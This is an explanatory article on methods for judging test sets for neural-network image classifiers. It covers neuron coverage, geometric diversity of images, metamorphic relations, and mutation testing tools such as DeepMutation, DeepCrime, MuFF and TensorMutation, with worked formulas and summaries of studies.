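| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

As a check, they added 85% of a group's images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. If the group's errors have a common cause, the network should improve on the held-out images. Improvement would not prove a common cause, though, since more training on difficult images may help even without one.

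The 85 groups are a better guide to what needs repair than the 9,270 errors, but their number depends on settings such as the smallest allowed group. The researchers chose settings that gave compact, well-separated groups, so the number doesn't describe the network alone, as a count of bugs would describe a program. The networks were also poor by current standards, and LeNet-5 got only 88% of the handwritten digits right.

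A face recogniser that only compares two pictures doesn't predict a class, so a tester could sort its failures by edit and by the causes described earlier. For example, the tester could group all the glasses failures that correcting the crop fixes.

### Neuron coverage

If a test finds few failures, either the system is good or the test set is weak. Programmers have long checked for weak tests by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, because tests cannot reveal bugs in code they never run. Code coverage does not work for neural networks, because almost every image runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that a handful of inputs ran 100% of the code of each network tested but activated less than 34% of the neurons.

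*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test image activates / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. In a network of 1,000 neurons, one image might activate 400 and a second might activate 300, including 100 that the first did not. Together, the two images cover 500 neurons, or 50%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two refinements. One divides the range of each neuron's output during training into sections and counts how many sections the test images reach. The other measures how much an image's activations differ from those of the training images.

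The analogy with code is weak because a line of code that no test has run is a definite gap, whereas nobody knows what an inactive neuron would have contributed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that a few images are often enough for high neuron coverage. In their experiments on four image collections and five networks, none of the coverage measures correlated with the number of fault groups that a set of natural images detected. Other studies had found a positive correlation, but with adversarial images. Unusual pixel patterns may both activate rarely used neurons and cause errors, which would produce a correlation even if coverage did not help find ordinary faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also cites several studies that cast doubt on coverage as a guide for making test images.

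*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) did find that coverage of "critical pathways", rather than of all neurons, correlated significantly with the share of failed tests in every network. However, the test images were synthetic, and a high share of failed tests may come from one fault that many images trigger.

### Diversity of images and relations

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a measure that ignores the network under test. Geometric diversity uses the VGG-16 features of the test images, arranged as the rows of a matrix V:

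G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the feature vectors span. With two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1, while images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions and give G = 0.36. Two identical images give 0. Sets with higher geometric diversity tended to detect more fault groups, and the measure clearly outperformed coverage. It also works for an online service, since the tester needs only the images. But a meaningless smudge can raise G because it is very different from every other image, so it makes sense to remove invalid mutants before calculating diversity.

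A metamorphic test can also be weak because its relations are too similar. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose that the seeds should satisfy an existing coverage criterion and that the tester should use each seed with at least k relations that set different conditions on the outputs. On seven ordinary programs, test sets that met these requirements more fully usually detected more faults. By this standard, Zhu and colleagues' 13 edits count as only one relation, because they all require the similarity score to reach 80. A tester could add a second relation by testing pairs of different people, but not by adding a fourteenth edit.

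### Network mutants

Mutation testing checks for weak tests more directly, by planting faults. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks with a tool that alters a network in two ways.

Eight operators change the training data or the training program, so the network has to be trained again. They duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to some of the training images, add or remove a layer, or remove the activation functions that make a layer's output nonlinear. Eight others are much faster because they change a network that is already trained. They add random noise to its weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons), shuffle a neuron's weights, block a neuron, reverse the sign of its signal, swap two neurons, disable or add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions.

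The tester then measures the test set as follows:

1. Run the original network on the labelled test images and keep only the images that it classifies correctly.
2. Make the network mutants.
3. Discard any network mutant that gets more than 20% of the kept images wrong, because almost any test would expose it.
4. Run the kept images through the remaining network mutants and record the errors.

In ordinary mutation testing, one test that detects a mutant is enough to "kill" it. Ma and colleagues found this too easy for networks. With thousands of test images, nearly every network mutant gets at least one wrong, so even a mediocre test set would score close to 100%. They count classes instead. A network mutant is killed for a class if it misclassifies at least one kept image of that class:

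mutation score = total number of classes killed / (number of network mutants × number of classes)

For example, if a classifier has four classes and the tester makes three network mutants, the test images might expose errors in two classes of the first mutant, all four classes of the second and one class of the third. The score would be (2 + 4 + 1) / (3 × 4) = 58%, whereas the ordinary score would be 3 / 3 = 100%.

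To check that the score reflects quality, Ma and colleagues compared test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes with sets drawn mostly from one class. The even sets always scored higher, which was almost certain because the score counts classes and the uneven sets contained few images of nine of them. More convincingly, the network mutants also made errors on a larger share of the images in the even sets.

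A tester can use the score to see whether altered images add anything to their seeds. If 200 photographs of cats and dogs score 40% and the same photographs with added fog score 65%, the fog exposes differences that the originals missed. But the first step removes every image that the original network gets wrong, so the failures already counted do not affect the score. Ma and colleagues also note that images near the boundary between two classes kill the most network mutants. An unrecognisable smudge may lie near such a boundary, so invalid images can raise the score if the original network happens to give them the expected label.

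Mutation testing can also evaluate metamorphic relations without labels. A relation detects a network mutant if it holds for the original network and fails for the altered one. Panichella and Liem review an early example in which Xie and colleagues planted ordinary bugs in classification programs to see whether metamorphic tests would find them.

### Deciding when a network mutant is killed

Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so two networks trained with the same program and data differ slightly. Altering them can magnify the difference. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) trained two digit classifiers in the same way and inverted neurons in both. The accuracies of the two mutants differed by 63 percentage points. Even two mutants made this way from the same trained network differed by 44 points. A test set might therefore kill one mutant but not another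 made with the same operator.

DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, deals with this by training the network 20 times for each change it makes to the training program or data, and treating the 20 results as a single network mutant. It also trains the original 20 times. DeepCrime aims for more realistic faults as well. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its 24 operators come from 793 real faults in deep-learning systems. They include mislabelling or removing part of the training data, lowering the learning rate, and choosing a different loss function.

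The test set kills the network mutant if the difference between the two groups of accuracies is statistically significant, usually with a p-value below 0.05, and large enough compared with the spread within each group. The usual measure of size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

If the original networks average 98.0%, the altered networks average 97.7%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, then d = 1. With 20 networks in each group, the p-value is about 0.003, so the test set kills this network mutant. If the altered networks averaged 97.9%, d would be 0.33 and the p-value about 0.3, so the mutant would survive.

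Many operators have a setting, such as the share of training images that receive noise. DeepCrime assumes that a network is most sensitive to its own training images, so it ignores settings that even these cannot detect:

score for an operator = settings killed by both the test and training images / settings killed by the training images

In an example from Kim and colleagues, the training images detect noise in 30% or more of the data and the test images detect it only at 50% or more, so the score is (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), the score for the whole test set is the average over all operators. If two more operators scored 1.00 and 0.40, the average would be 0.70.

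This rule has a flaw, because adding images to a test set can stop it from killing a network mutant. The same group showed this in a later report, *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025). They made a mutant of a digit classifier by changing its batch size, the number of images it processes between updates, and tested the mutant on growing sets of images. A set of 800 images killed it, but the same set with 100 more did not. The difference in accuracy between the original and altered networks shrinks if both get the new images right or both get them wrong.

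Kim and colleagues propose testing each image separately. Suppose 17 of 20 original networks classify an image correctly, but only 11 of 20 altered ones do. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the alteration had no effect. The p-value is 0.082, so the image does not kill the network mutant. If 18 original networks were correct instead of 17, the p-value would be 0.031 and the image would kill the mutant. A test set needs only one such image to kill a mutant, and adding more images cannot undo the kill. To compare test sets that kill the same network mutants, Kim and colleagues suggest counting the killing images.

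When thousands of images are tested separately, some will show a significant difference by chance. If a network gets an image right about half the time, Fisher's test with 20 networks in each group will wrongly report a difference roughly once in 50 tries. A test set with several hundred such images would probably "kill" an unaltered network. The proposal lets the tester require more than one killing image, but the report leaves experiments on the new rule to future work.

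### Doubts about the analogy

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, question whether mutation testing as applied to machine learning is mutation testing at all. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training images are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the trained network is the program. An operator that mislabels training images therefore changes the tests, although mutation testing is supposed to change the program and leave the tests alone.

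Operators that change a trained network do alter the program, but often in ways that the training algorithm, which acts as the programmer, never would, such as duplicating a layer. Ordinary mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble real mistakes, and that tests which detect simple bugs also detect most complicated ones. Panichella and Liem find both assumptions hard to apply to neural networks. It is unclear when a network is nearly correct, because one that fits its training data perfectly has probably overfitted. It is also unclear what counts as a small change, because repeating the training can produce a rather different network.

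One possible reply is that network mutants need not be realistic. Ma and colleagues had already written that their operators were meant to measure test data, not to imitate human mistakes. The question is then whether test sets with high scores also find more faults. Kim and colleagues' report on the kill rule cites a study by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues with evidence that they do. Of the scores that study compared, the one that counts classes correlated most strongly with the share of faults a test set detected. As before, a fault meant a group of similar errors.

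Another reply is to measure how realistic network mutants are. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, collected 86 reproducible faults from deep-learning projects, together with the corrected versions. They made network mutants of each corrected version and compared the test inputs that detected the network mutant with those that detected the real fault. If 40 inputs detect the network mutant, 60 detect the fault and 20 detect both, then

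coupling = 20 / 40 = 0.5

overlap = 20 / (40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25

Ahmed and colleagues compared DeepCrime, which creates mutants by retraining the network, with a successor of *DeepMutation* that alters trained networks, run with two sets of settings. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64. These counts resolve ties in favour of DeepCrime, but it also did better in statistical tests that do not depend on how ties are resolved.

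Even so, the resemblance was modest. For most of DeepCrime's operators, the median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the median overlap was at most about 0.25. A coupling of 0.5 can arise by chance: if half of all inputs detect a fault, its coupling with an unrelated network mutant would be 0.5. DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, while *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* found that real faults can combine several.

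### Cheaper network mutants

Retraining is slow. In one comparison on a small digit classifier, DeepCrime, which retrains the network, needed more than 123 hours, while the tool that alters trained networks needed less than 49 minutes. A face recogniser takes far longer to train than a digit classifier, and a company that buys one usually has neither the data nor the program used to train it.

Kim and colleagues' tool MuFF tries to make better network mutants without retraining. Its two operators weaken connections instead of scrambling them, and it searches for settings that make a fault neither trivial nor impossible to detect. To judge the result, they compare a normal test set with a deliberately weak one that contains only images the network classifies with high confidence:

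sensitivity = (score of the normal set − score of the weak set) / score of the normal set

If the normal test set scores 0.8 and the weak one 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75. Across four networks and datasets, MuFF's average sensitivity was 25 percentage points higher than DeepCrime's, so it is better at telling a weak test set from a strong one. MuFF also generated network mutants 61 times faster. The study did not measure whether MuFF's faults resemble real ones.

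Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, instead trained a network to predict the effects of retraining. It learned from 25,252 pairs of original networks and DeepCrime mutants, and it changes a new network's weights directly. The researchers compared its output with real faults in 12 programs. As a control, they made random changes of the same size as the predicted ones.

| Source of the network mutants | Median overlap with real faults |
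|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 |
| Successor of *DeepMutation* | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's lead was statistically significant only over the tool in the last row. The random changes came close to DeepCrime, although they were not based on real faults. Much of what looks like realism may therefore come from making changes of about the right size. The comparison covered only 12 programs, so it is imprecise, and two of the programs had almost useless test sets, one with just seven inputs. All the networks were multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than the networks in modern face recognisers, so it is unknown whether the method would work for vision systems.
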